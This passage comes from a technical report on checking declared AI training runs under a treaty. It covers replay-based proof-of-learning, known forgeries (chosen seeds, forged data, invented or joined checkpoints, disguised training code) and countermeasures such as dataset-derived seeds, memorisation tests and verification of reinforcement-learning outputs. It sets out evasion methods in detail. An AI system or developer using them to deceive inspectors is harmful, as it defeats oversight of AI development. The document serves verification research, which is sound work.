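When a replayed segment matches the record, the inspector knows that the declared code and data lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next. But the developer may have reached those checkpoints some other way, or faked segments that the inspector didn't choose to replay. Proof-of-learning was meant to make forging a convincing record take too much computing to be worthwhile.

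### The argument from working backwards

Jia and colleagues considered a thief who tries to fake the log by starting from the finished weights and undoing the training one step at a time. To undo a step, the thief must find earlier weights for which

earlier weights − learning rate × gradient at the earlier weights = later weights

The gradient depends on the earlier weights, which the thief doesn't know, so the thief has to guess them, compute the gradient and check whether the equation holds. Checking one guess takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Undoing the whole run therefore takes at least as much computing as training did, unless the thief can do it in fewer, larger steps.

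Jia and colleagues tested this shortcut by undoing 50 steps of training on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. At learning rates above 0.0001, the errors soon grew too large for the log to pass. A forged log must also begin with weights that look random. When the researchers undid all 50 steps of a run on larger image classifiers, the resulting weights failed a statistical test for random starting weights.

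The proved part of the argument consists of two theorems about uncertainty. Under the first, if rounding noise disturbs every step independently, uncertainty about the path grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Under the second, tracing the path backwards involves at least as much uncertainty. A thief therefore has almost no chance of recovering the exact log.

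However, the thief doesn't need to recover the exact log, because any log that passes the check will do. A huge number of possible paths doesn't make it hard to find one of them. The paper's most important claim is that undoing a run always takes at least as much computing as training, but this is only a conjecture. It also covers just one family of methods for undoing training steps, and the thief may not need to undo any. The paper's theorems depend on rounding noise, which deterministic training removes.

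### How the original scheme failed

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published forgeries that passed the check and took less computation than training. Fang and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's designers, found that these worked only against a lenient inspector, such as one who replayed 100 steps at a time and accepted a 10 per cent difference. When they made both settings ten times stricter, the forgery failed.

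They then produced their own forgeries, which worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computing. The forgeries exploited the tolerance for rounding noise and the predictable choice of segments. An inspector can choose segments at random, but nobody had a good enough model of the noise to set the best tolerance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists forgery-resistant proof-of-learning as a problem for future work.

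*PoLO* (2025) avoids the known forgeries by dropping replay. The developer hides a chain of watermarks in the weights, each derived from the previous stage of training, and the verifier checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy. This could help settle who owns a model, but it would be little use for checking a treaty declaration about training data, because the verifier doesn't look at the data.

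### The known kinds of forgery

Choi and colleagues designed their tools to answer the published forgeries, which fall into four broad classes:

- The developer declares starting weights that look random but that it chose because they make the finished model easy to reach.
- The developer makes up data, or reorders real data, to steer the declared training towards a model it already has.
- The developer invents some of the checkpoints and hopes that the inspector won't replay those segments.
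- The developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another and declares them as a single run.

Replay is less likely to catch chosen starting weights and made-up data, because every segment may match. Replaying an affected segment exposes invented checkpoints and joined runs, but a join may affect only one segment in a thousand. To catch these, Choi and colleagues add tests of the whole record that need little compute, including some that measure how well the model has memorized its most recent training data. A developer can also do most of the training as declared but secretly add or leave out some data.

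### Why a state is harder to stop than a thief

A state that has broken an agreement doesn't need to work backwards, because it already has the true transcript and only has to disguise the parts that break the rules. It may also put more resources into the disguise than the run used, so Jia and colleagues' conjecture would offer little protection here even if it were true.

Snapshots logged by chips may add a further weakness, because each one captures only a slice of the weights, which a forger might find easier to match than the whole model. Shavit's intuition is that matching a slice would be about as hard, since the layers around it would need a believable history too.

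Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors can limit how much computing a state can use for forgery. If the inspectors account for nearly all the chip time at known data centres, and know there are no large hidden ones, the state can't secretly use as much computing for a forgery as it used for the run. The problem then looks more like the original one, in which the forger had limited computing.

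This helps against forgeries that need a lot of compute, but not against those that need little. At the site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could pass off about 460,000 chip-days as inefficiency, or about 44 per cent of what the example run used. Some of Fang and colleagues' forgeries would have needed far less compute than the original training.

The reply is also partly circular, because inspectors would use replay to confirm the chip-time accounts, then rely on those accounts to argue that nobody could have forged the replayed records. An operator could inflate the accounts by declaring the same job several times or by padding its code with calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for both duplicate jobs and unused calculations, and think the latter would be harder to find.

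### Deriving the starting weights and data order from the dataset

The main defence against chosen starting weights and made-up data is to take both choices away from the developer. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, a seed computed from the dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the data:

1. The developer fixes the dataset and hashes each item in it.
2. It joins these hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed.
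3. A public pseudorandom generator turns the seed into the starting weights.
4. A second public generator uses the seed to shuffle the dataset. The developer sets aside the last items in the shuffled order for testing and trains on the rest in that order.
5. The inspector later recomputes the seed from the hashes and checks that the recorded starting weights and data order are the ones it produces.

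In symbols, with H for the hash function, d₁ to dₐ for the items, r for the developer's number and ∥ for joining:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₐ) ∥ r)

Suppose the developer wants to include a document that will push the weights in a particular direction. To design it, the developer needs to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. Those weights depend on the starting weights and on all the data the model has already trained on. Both depend on the seed, which depends on the document. Changing one character of the document changes the starting weights and the order of all the data, so the model will no longer have the weights the document was designed for.

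If a developer replaces a forbidden document with a harmless one after training, the seed changes and no longer produces the recorded starting weights. The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data. A cheat could try different values of r, but each of the about 4.3 billion possible values gives an unrelated result, so they can only keep guessing.

The scheme takes little extra work. A programmable chip that hashes 410 gigabits a second would process the example run's 60 TB in about 20 minutes. The inspector needs only the hashes to check the seed, so this step doesn't expose the data. The scheme does restrict how developers train. OPEN-1B's seed of 42 wouldn't qualify, because the team could have picked any number. Developers who save their best data for the end of a run would need to agree on a rule for that, with random order inside each stage. The scheme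 also doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist when the run begins.

### What the seed argument leaves unproved

Choi and colleagues treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a completely random output for each new input. No real function does this, and they leave the choice of a suitable substitute to later work.

A verifier also has to rule out a developer who keeps the declared data fixed and tries different seeds until honest training happens to produce the forbidden model. The argument for ruling this out uses a symmetry of neural networks. Each layer contains many units that do similar jobs, and swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the model does. A layer of 10 units has about 3.6 million possible arrangements, and a layer of 1,000 has about 10²⁵⁶⁷.

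If the developer rearranged the starting weights in one of these ways, training would produce the same finished model with its weights rearranged in the same way. Random starting weights are equally likely to come in any of these arrangements, so training is equally likely to end at any arrangement of the finished model. If these arrangements are far apart, training from a random start has almost no chance of ending near one particular list of weights.

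The argument fails if training from different starting weights leads to similar final weights. A model with a single linear layer reaches roughly the same weights from any start. Some larger networks do too, for example when every correct answer in the data is zero and training drives all the weights to zero. Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which large networks ended up with many different sets of weights, but they don't prove which models and datasets behave this way. An inspector could at least rearrange a finished model's weights and measure how far apart the versions are.

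The argument about made-up data has a similar gap. It assumes that someone designing the data must know the current weights to steer them. Somebody might discover data that pushes almost any set of weights in the same direction, although no known method does this. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a run's gradients are suspiciously alike, which might reveal such data.

### Swapping the data after the run

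A developer that was free to choose the seed could keep the genuine checkpoints and change only the declared data. Researchers call this data forging. The developer replaces a batch with a different one that would have moved the weights by almost the same amount, and blames the small difference on rounding.

Earlier studies reported that forged batches came close enough to pass, which would make it very hard to establish what data a model was trained on. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) asked whether those batches match as closely as honest replays do. They trained four small models on tables, images or text, the largest with 5.7 million weights. They then replayed each run ten times, one step at a time, and recorded the largest differences.

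In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, no honest replay differed by more than about one millionth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. Batch size made little difference, but less precise arithmetic mattered much more. For LeNet, the honest error rose from about 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic to as much as 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. The researchers then ran the published forging methods on the same training records.

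| Arithmetic | Share of the batch replaced | Forged error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or standard 16-bit | All | At least 10,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | All | About 100 times larger |
| 32-bit | 1 example in 2,000 | About 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | 1 example in 100 | About the same at best, often 10 times larger |

An inspector with a well-chosen threshold would easily catch a developer who replaced whole batches. Replacing a single example is harder to detect because the rest of the batch masks its effect. These forgeries worked best when the model already predicted the example well, since such an example barely changes the weights. Early in training, or for examples the model predicted poorly, the methods couldn't produce a good substitute.

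Replacing even 1 per cent of every batch in the example run could let a developer hide 150 billion tokens. Large runs also tend to use low-precision arithmetic, where forgeries in the tests were hardest to tell from the numerical noise in an honest run. The largest model tested was about 175,000 times smaller than the one in the example run, so these results don't show how well such a forgery would work at that scale.

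The results also depend on the threshold. Honest replays of LeNet differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. With deterministic settings, the difference fell to zero on the same type but rose to 10⁻⁶ across types. An inspector who set the threshold at 10⁻⁸ after testing only one type of chip would reject an honest developer who had used another. Raising the threshold to avoid this might let some forgeries pass. Exact replay avoids the problem because the inspector can require a perfect match, which the published forgery methods can't produce.

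Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a perfect forgery is possible. For a simple type of network trained on one example at a time, they proved that two different examples never produce the same gradient. With larger batches, they proved that under certain conditions infinitely many different batches produce the same gradient. But the batches they could construct weren't valid data. For example, some images contained pixel values that no real image file can hold. They conjecture that finding a valid batch would take an impractical amount of computing, even for very simple models.

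### Code that only looks like training

A replay runs the developer's own code, which might appear to train a model while actually copying in weights that the developer prepared earlier and hid in the data. Each segment would still match exactly, because the inspector's replay would copy in the same weights.

Baker and colleagues think that random starting weights and data order might stop this. The protection looks incomplete, because the developer could have finished the forbidden run before it fixed the declared data. They therefore propose that inspectors accept only code with the structure of gradient descent:

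new weights = old weights + u(all gradients so far)

gradient = slope of the loss for the current weights and batch

The developer supplies the code in separate parts. One part runs the model on a batch and returns the loss, another computes the gradient, and a third, written u above, turns gradients into a change in the weights. The inspector's software isolates the parts and passes results between them, so u has no access to the data. The code for u must also be too short to hide a large model, perhaps under 10,000 characters. The inspector can check the gradient by computing it with separate, trusted code.

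This structure fits most common optimizers, including Adam. A popular variant of Adam also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the formula would need an extra term. The separated code may run slowly. If it does, the developer would also submit the fast version it actually used, and the inspector would check that the two give similar results.

Because developers need freedom to design their models, the restrictions leave the loss calculation as the main place where dishonest code could be hidden. For example, a dishonest loss function could reward the model for moving towards weights that the developer already had. Inspectors could have an AI model read this part of the code, or ask for a mathematical proof of how it behaves, although such proofs take a lot of work and limit how developers can write their programs. Inspectors only need to know how the code behaves on the declared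 data, which is easier than finding every possible backdoor in a program.

Checks on the data would also help. The example model's 16-bit weights take up 2 TB, about a thirtieth of the training data, and would look nothing like ordinary text unless the developer disguised them. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing token frequencies with normal ones, tracing a sample of documents to their sources, and measuring how well an existing model predicts the text. New kinds of data, especially text written by other models, could make an honestly declared dataset look unusual too.

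### Tests that the developer doesn't know about

Shavit points out that inspectors have an advantage over forgers because the developer must commit to its record before it knows how the inspectors will test it. Inspectors could build up a collection of secret tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. A state might design a record that passes every published test, but it couldn't be sure of passing the secret ones.

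Secret tests work better as a deterrent than as the basis of the whole system. Designers of security systems usually assume that an opponent will eventually learn how they work, and Fang and colleagues assume a forger who knows the inspector's threshold and method of choosing segments. A government with a good intelligence service might well discover the tests. An inspector may also have to reveal a test to justify an accusation, and other states can then prepare for it.

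Keeping the tests secret also conflicts with protecting the model. If the tests run on a trusted cluster, the developer will want to examine every program that accesses its weights, in case one leaks information. Baker and colleagues note that the inspector's tests need the same protection from the developer as the model needs from the inspector. A sensible compromise might be for a failed secret test to trigger more replays with published methods, so that no state is accused on evidence it can't examine.

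### Why there is no general proof of security

Choi and colleagues do not prove that their defences work. They acknowledge that tiny changes to the weights, which may be enough to plant a backdoor, would escape detection. A developer might also hide a large change by training for a while at a lower learning rate than it reports, or evade the defences by combining forgeries that they would catch individually.

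Fang and colleagues explain why it is so difficult to prove that such a scheme is secure. A proof would need an accurate model of rounding noise, so that the inspector could set the tolerance that leaves a forger the least room. Exact replay may remove that requirement, but somebody would still have to show that knowing a model's finished weights doesn't make it easier to find a second valid path to them. Training can end at many different sets of weights, and many paths may lead to the same set. Mathematicians don't understand this well enough to say how hard it would be to find a second path. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure scheme will have to wait for a better theory of deep learning, although they didn't find a practical attack that exploits this second gap.

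Newer schemes still rely largely on experiments. Liu and Sharma, for example, state without proof that checking their training record takes substantially less work than repeating the run, and they test this claim with experiments. Cryptographic proofs of every calculation would give a firmer guarantee, but Choi and colleagues judged them too slow to be practical for training.

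## Cheap tests that cover the whole record

A join between two runs may affect only one segment in a thousand, so random draws will usually miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore think that tests that need little computing, run on every segment, are a better defence against joined runs. The most developed of these tests, by Choi and colleagues, relies on the way language models memorise their training data. The inspector runs each checkpoint on a small sample of texts without training it further, which takes far less computing than a replay.

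### The memorisation score

A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage peaks straight after the model trains on the text and then fades. Each genuine checkpoint should therefore fit the data from the segment just before it unusually well, while an invented checkpoint should not. Choi and colleagues measure the effect with a score for each text:

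memorisation score = average loss on held-out data − loss on the text

Held-out data is the part of the dataset that the developer sets aside and never trains on. Because a lower loss means better predictions, a positive score means the model predicts this text better than it predicts held-out text on average.

Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never trained on them, so the inspector also looks at how the score changes between checkpoints:

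jump = score just after the segment − score just before it

The table shows how this might look for one slightly difficult text.

| Checkpoint | Average held-out loss | Loss on the text | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the segment | 3.00 | 3.05 | −0.05 |
| Just after the segment | 2.98 | 2.93 | 0.05 |
| Ten segments later | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.02 |

The jump is 0.10. If the developer had left this text out, the loss on it would probably have fallen only as much as the held-out average, to 3.03, and the jump would have been zero.

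One text is weak evidence because memorisation is erratic, so the inspector has to look for a pattern across many texts. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that models sometimes start to reproduce a text at a step where they trained on something else, and that text a model has forgotten can reappear at a later checkpoint.

To check the declared data order, the inspector finds the median jump for texts drawn from the whole dataset, then counts how many texts from one segment exceed it. If the declared order were false, about half would. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of a count that high or higher by chance is less than 1 in 500. Combining the counts from all segments gives much stronger evidence, even with only a few texts from each.

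This test helps enforce the rule that a seed computed from the dataset must determine the data order. The seed fixes the order the developer should have used, and the memorisation pattern indicates whether the checkpoints fit that order. The test can place a text in a segment but not at an exact step, so the developer must save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

### Estimating how much declared data the developer left out

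A developer might skip some of the data it claims to have trained on, such as examples meant to make the model safer. It might do this to make room for something forbidden. Choi and colleagues use the jumps to estimate the largest share of a segment that the developer could have skipped.

The inspector first measures the jumps for held-out texts and finds the value that separates the lowest 10 per cent from the rest. Few texts that the model has just trained on should fall below this value, because training raises their scores. Skipped texts behave like held-out texts, so about 10 per cent of them should fall below it.

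Suppose the inspector samples 1,000 declared texts from a segment and the developer skipped 200 of them. About 20 of the skipped texts will fall below the line, along with perhaps 4 of the 800 that the model did train on, making 24 in all, or 2.4 per cent of the sample. Dividing by 10 per cent gives 24 per cent, a little above the true figure of 20. In general,

largest share skipped ≈ share of declared texts below the line ÷ share of held-out texts below the line

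The result is an upper limit because the calculation counts every text below the line as skipped. A high result gives the inspector a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, since the model may just have memorised the segment weakly.

The calculation assumes that the developer skipped texts at random. A careful cheat could instead skip near-copies of texts it did use, because the model's loss on the skipped copies would fall anyway. Even with random skipping, the estimate is approximate, and in some of Choi and colleagues' tests it was below the true share.

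### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also used Pythia, a set of public models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published the exact order of the models' training data. They then simulated several deceptions.

| Deception | Model | Result |
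|---|---|---|
| Switching to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | GPT-2 | Weight change spiked, and memorisation of earlier segments stopped abruptly |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending an early one with a later one | GPT-2, Pythia 1B | Held-out loss looked normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing |
| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data | GPT-2 | The estimate distinguished all three from honest training |
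| Adding 50 per cent more data of the same kind to one segment | GPT-2 | Memorisation looked normal, but weight change spiked |
| Adding 5 per cent more data, all of it computer code, to one segment | GPT-2 | Memorisation looked normal, but weight change spiked |
| Adding 1/32 more data of the same kind to one segment | Pythia 70M | Replay exposed it, and weight change spiked when the segment was in the middle of the run |

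A forger can't easily avoid both kinds of test. Blending checkpoints, for example, hides the large weight change at a join by dividing it into small steps, but training on the declared data didn't produce those steps, so the blended checkpoints don't fit that data unusually well.

The inspector can look for a join between two runs by checking whether a checkpoint still predicts texts from several segments back slightly better than held-out text. This advantage fades gradually in an honest run but disappears at once at a join, because the second run never trained on those texts in that order.

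For GPT-2 and Pythia 1B, a 1 per cent sample of the data was enough to reveal the pattern, and sometimes 0.1 per cent was enough. The test was less reliable on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights. Near the end of that model's training, texts it had just trained on looked much like held-out texts, and the estimate of skipped data was too high to be useful even when the developer had skipped nothing. For GPT-2 and the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, the estimate stayed close to zero in honest runs.

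Longer segments make the estimate less precise, because the model has more time to forget the texts at the start. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, the estimate for an honest Pythia 1B run was about 5 per cent. Each of those segments covered about 10 billion tokens, not far from the 15 billion in each of the example run's thousand segments. If the same limit applied, the inspector couldn't rule out that the developer had skipped up to 5 per cent of the declared data, or 750 billion tokens.

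These were all simple forgeries. Someone who knew about the test could briefly train each blended checkpoint on the texts declared for its segment, which might create the expected pattern. Choi and colleagues did not try this. Replay would still expose the forgery, but only if the inspector drew an affected segment.

### What the tests cost

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The inspector makes four loss measurements for each segment, each on a sample equal to 1 per cent of the segment's data: two on the segment's own texts, before and after training, one on held-out texts and one on texts from the rest of the run. Measuring the loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent. This excludes the replays of suspicious segments and the extra measurements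 needed to look for joins.

For the example run, 1.3 per cent of the training compute is about 35,000 chip-days, or 34 days on 1,024 chips. Replaying 59 of the run's 1,000 segments would take 154,000 chip-days and leave the other 941 unchecked.

The tests could probably use much less compute, because the precision of the results depends more on how many texts are sampled than on what share of the data they make up. One per cent of a GPT-2 segment was about 5 million tokens, but 1 per cent of a segment in the example run would be 150 million. If 5 million tokens per segment were also enough for the example run, the tests would take about 1,100 chip-days, or just over a day on the same chips.

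### Why extra data is hardest to catch

The memorisation test works only on texts the inspector has, and a developer who secretly adds data won't hand it over. That is why the test detected nothing wrong in GPT-2's training even when a segment contained 50 per cent more data than declared. The inspector has to look for side effects of the extra data, mainly a larger change in the weights, and then confirm the suspicion by replay.

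These side effects get harder to spot as the addition gets smaller. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested, 1/32 of a segment, would be about 470 million tokens in the example run. Even a few hundred million tokens of carefully chosen text might teach a model a lot about a narrow subject, such as a class of weapons.

A developer could also remove an equal amount of declared data to keep the weight change normal. The inspector might then catch the missing data, but only if it exceeded the few per cent that the estimate can't rule out.

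An inspector who suspects a particular source, such as a known collection of biological sequences, could also measure the jumps on that source at every checkpoint, as if the developer had declared it. This wouldn't help with text the inspector has never seen, such as classified reports or data that another model generated for the purpose.

### Evidence from larger models

Researchers at first disagreed about whether the order of training data affects what a model memorises. The team that built Pythia expected models to memorise later data more strongly, but its early experiments found no effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study training, reports that better methods later confirmed the team's expectation.

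Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) provided some of that evidence in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They measured how well Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights predicted about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training. Like Choi and colleagues, they compared the improvement on texts the model had trained on with the improvement on texts it hadn't. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The 70-million-weight model showed no lasting memorisation, so an inspector couldn't use older segments to find a join in a model like that.

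They also found that the immediate effect was weaker late in training, when the learning rate was lower. This is a problem for an inspector, because developers often save their best data for the end, and a dishonest developer might do the same with forbidden data.

*Hubble* (2025) tested the fading directly by inserting chosen passages at set points in training. Memorisation rose while the model was training on the passages, peaked after the last one and then declined. But each passage appeared 256 times, while a large run may use most of its texts only once.

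Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of training order in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They checked whether a finished model assigns higher probability to texts from later in its training, using Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights and datasets of 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. If the developer shuffled the data, the probabilities from an unrelated model should correlate with that order only by chance, so the inspector can calculate the exact probability of a false match. The correlations they found were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but became unmistakable over enough texts.

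The test also revealed what looks like an error in a public record. In its documentation, EleutherAI describes one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights as trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the model's predictions matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates. The probability of such a match by chance was about 1 in 10⁶⁰. This could have happened without anyone lying, but an inspector would want to find this kind of mismatch between a model and its declared data.

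The test also often worked on fine-tuned models. For all but six of the more than 40 tested, the chance of a false match was at most 1 in 100 million. An inspector could therefore use it to check that a model on sale descends from a declared run. But the test couldn't rule out undeclared training data, because a model trained on the declared data plus some extra would still show the link.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured how well about 600 finished models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, predicted each part of their training data. The best-predicted part was often some way before the end, depending on the learning rate and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. An inspector who expected every model to predict its last data best could therefore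 wrongly suspect an honest developer. But Bergsma and colleagues could predict this pattern from the training settings, so the inspector could work out in advance what an honest run should look like.

They also found that the effect shrinks as the number of training tokens per weight rises. This may partly explain the poor results for the smallest Pythia model, which trained on about 4,300 tokens per weight, compared with 300 for Pythia 1B and about 70 for GPT-2. The example run uses only 15, so the test should work better on it. A smaller model trained for much longer might be harder to check.

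The underlying effect therefore has good support in models with up to 12 billion weights, about an eightieth the size of the example model. There is much less evidence that testing for it catches forgeries, because nobody appears to have repeated Choi and colleagues' simulated deceptions on a language model with more than 1 billion weights.

### Other tests of the whole record

Memorisation is one of several patterns that Baker and colleagues suggest checking in every honest run.

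| Test | What it might reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight changes | Joined runs or substantial extra data | Worked in several small tests, but nobody has set a reliable threshold |
| Smoothness of held-out loss | Crudely joined or invented checkpoints | Blended checkpoints passed it |
| Fit to scaling laws | A run much larger than declared | Proposed, but not tested on forged records |
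| Similarity among gradients | Data or code that keeps pushing the weights towards a chosen model | Proposed against attacks that nobody has yet demonstrated |

The size of the weight changes is the most useful of these, because it responds to extra data that the memorisation test misses. But the size also varies over an honestly declared run, so the inspector has to compare each segment with its neighbours.

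Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If a model performs much better than the formula predicts for its declared data, the developer may have trained it for longer than it declared. Better data or a better design could also explain the result, and Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise and may hold only for certain kinds of training. A poor fit is therefore a reason to ask the developer questions but weak grounds for an accusation.

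Baker and colleagues think the gradient test might catch a dishonest loss function as well as steering data. A forger might respond by making individual gradients look varied while keeping their average in the direction the forger needs, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the average too.

All of these tests work only if the inspector computes the figures from the committed files. *SciCheck* shows the risk of relying on the developer's own figures. Its first layer looks for oddities in the gradient and weight statistics the trainer reports. In simulations, cheats skipped part of the training and filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from the part they had run. Three detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent, and only replay caught the cheats.

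### The access these tests need

Whole-record tests expose more of the model than replay does. Replaying 59 segments opens at most 118 checkpoints, while testing every segment in the example run opens all thousand checkpoints and a sample of data from each segment. The developer would also have to keep every checkpoint until the tests were finished. If the developer deleted most checkpoints during the run to save storage, the inspector would have to test each block before it was deleted.

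Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on a secure cluster, as Shavit suggests for replay. The results also need some protection, since a memorisation score for a particular text indicates whether the model trained on it, so the cluster could report only which segments need a replay.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test needs much less access because it uses a finished model's predictions, not its weights. They suggest that a developer who doesn't want to reveal all its data could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. An inspector could then check the link between a model and its declared run before either side had built a secure cluster, but would still need the checkpoints to check for joins, skipped data and secret additions.

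## Runs whose training data are made along the way

The checks described so far assume that the training data exist before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks that a grader scores. The developer can't hash these attempts in advance or shuffle them with a seed, because each one depends on weights that earlier attempts helped change.

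Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning as central to how leading developers train models. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, so for 18 months its gains came from training after pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports a similar shift at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. The best share of computing to spend on reinforcement learning is less clear. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), that share rose from 5 to 32 per cent as budgets grew, but the result is for a model with only 20 million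 weights.

### One update and the record it needs

The company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-weight model on maths and programming problems, as Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe. Each round had four stages:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems.
2. A program gave each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a deduction for missing a requested length.
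3. The trainer compared each score with the average for the same problem.
4. Eight training steps, each on 512 answers, made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25 (ignoring length). If all 16 get the same score, the differences are zero and the model would learn nothing from them, so the system discarded such groups and generated more.

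To replay a round, an inspector needs the code, settings and checkpoints, as before, and also:

- every answer, including the discarded ones, and the batch each answer went into
- every score, and the exact version of the grader
- the random seed and settings the model used to write each answer
- the version of the weights that wrote it
- anything that outside tools returned, and the state they were in.

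Developers don't necessarily keep all of this. *SKT* (2026) describes a system that generates training examples and logs the grader's verdict on each attempt, but discards the rejected attempts. Under a treaty, developers would have to keep these too, just as they would have to keep the records of failed branches.

The answers take up little space. If the example model wrote 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens in each round, a thousand rounds would produce 164 gigabytes of text. Every version of the weights can also be stored compactly, by saving only the changes from one step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that reinforcement learning changes the weights so slowly that about 99 per cent of them, when rounded to 16 bits, stay the same between steps. For a 7-billion-weight model,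 saving only the changes took about a hundredth of the space of a full copy and still allowed exact reconstruction.

At that rate, a thousand successive versions of the example model would take up about 20 TB. They would be enough to check the answers, which the model writes with 16-bit weights. Replaying the training steps would still require full checkpoints, because almost every value in the 32-bit master copy and the optimizer's state changes between versions.

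### Replaying the weight updates

Once the answers and scores are recorded, the inspector can treat them as ordinary training data and replay the updates between two checkpoints, as in pretraining.

Long replays may fail, however. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the answers from a 1,000-step run of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They repeated the updates from the beginning with the same answers, scores and settings. The replayed model improved at first, but its score on a maths test fell almost to zero by step 100. Correcting for the difference between the original and replayed models delayed the collapse until about step 600.

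Their explanation involves subtracting the average score, which has no effect on the average update as long as the model being trained wrote the answers. Once rounding differences have moved the replayed model slightly away from the original, the subtraction pushes it further away. Exactly repeatable arithmetic would avoid the problem. Otherwise, inspectors could restart from a recorded checkpoint every few steps, but they would first have to measure how far honest replays drift.

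### Checking that the model wrote the answers

A developer could have a forbidden model write the answers and declare them as the work of a permitted one. Every weight update would replay correctly, and the permitted model could pick up the forbidden model's abilities. Sheng and colleagues got this kind of copying to work by training the original base model to imitate answers saved from a reinforcement-learning run, ignoring the scores. Using only the last of the 1,000 batches, they came within one percentage point of the reinforcement-learning results on each of three tests. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches.

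Inspectors also need to check the answers the model generated to account for the run's computing. In the run that Jaghouar and colleagues describe, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as training on them, so replaying only the training updates would confirm less than a fifth of the total.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check a recorded answer by feeding it into the model and testing each token given the ones before it. Having the model answer the same question again is a less reliable test, because a rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer then changes too. They cite an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts, although it always chose the most likely next token. Feeding in the recorded answer is also faster, because chips can process a finished answer all at once but must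 generate a new answer one token at a time.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's answer against numbers from inside the model. As the model writes, the system records the 128 largest values in its last layer every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The inspector recomputes these values from the finished answer and allows for small differences. In tests on models with 8 to 70 billion weights, TOPLOC accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer from a different model or an altered prompt. It accepted an answer if at most 38 of the 128 values had large mismatches. Honest answers had at most 28 such mismatches when the chips or software varied, while answers from altered prompts had at least 67.

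TOPLOC may not show which version of a model produced an answer. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to the weights are much harder to detect. TOPLOC also can't show that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a cheat could write any text, run it through the declared model and record valid numbers.

Their method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. To choose the next token, a model rates every possibility, and the software adds some randomness:

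chosen token = the one with the highest (rating + temperature × random number)

The temperature sets how much randomness affects the choice of token. An inspector with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so if the record is honest, only rounding can change which token has the highest total. In experiments, the inspector's choice matched the recorded token more than 98 per cent of the time. When they differ, the inspector measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total, then averages this gap over many tokens.

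The table shows roughly how many tokens it took to detect different changes, in tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights.

| Change | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, or a false seed | 100–500 for the 8-billion-weight models, up to a few thousand for the largest |
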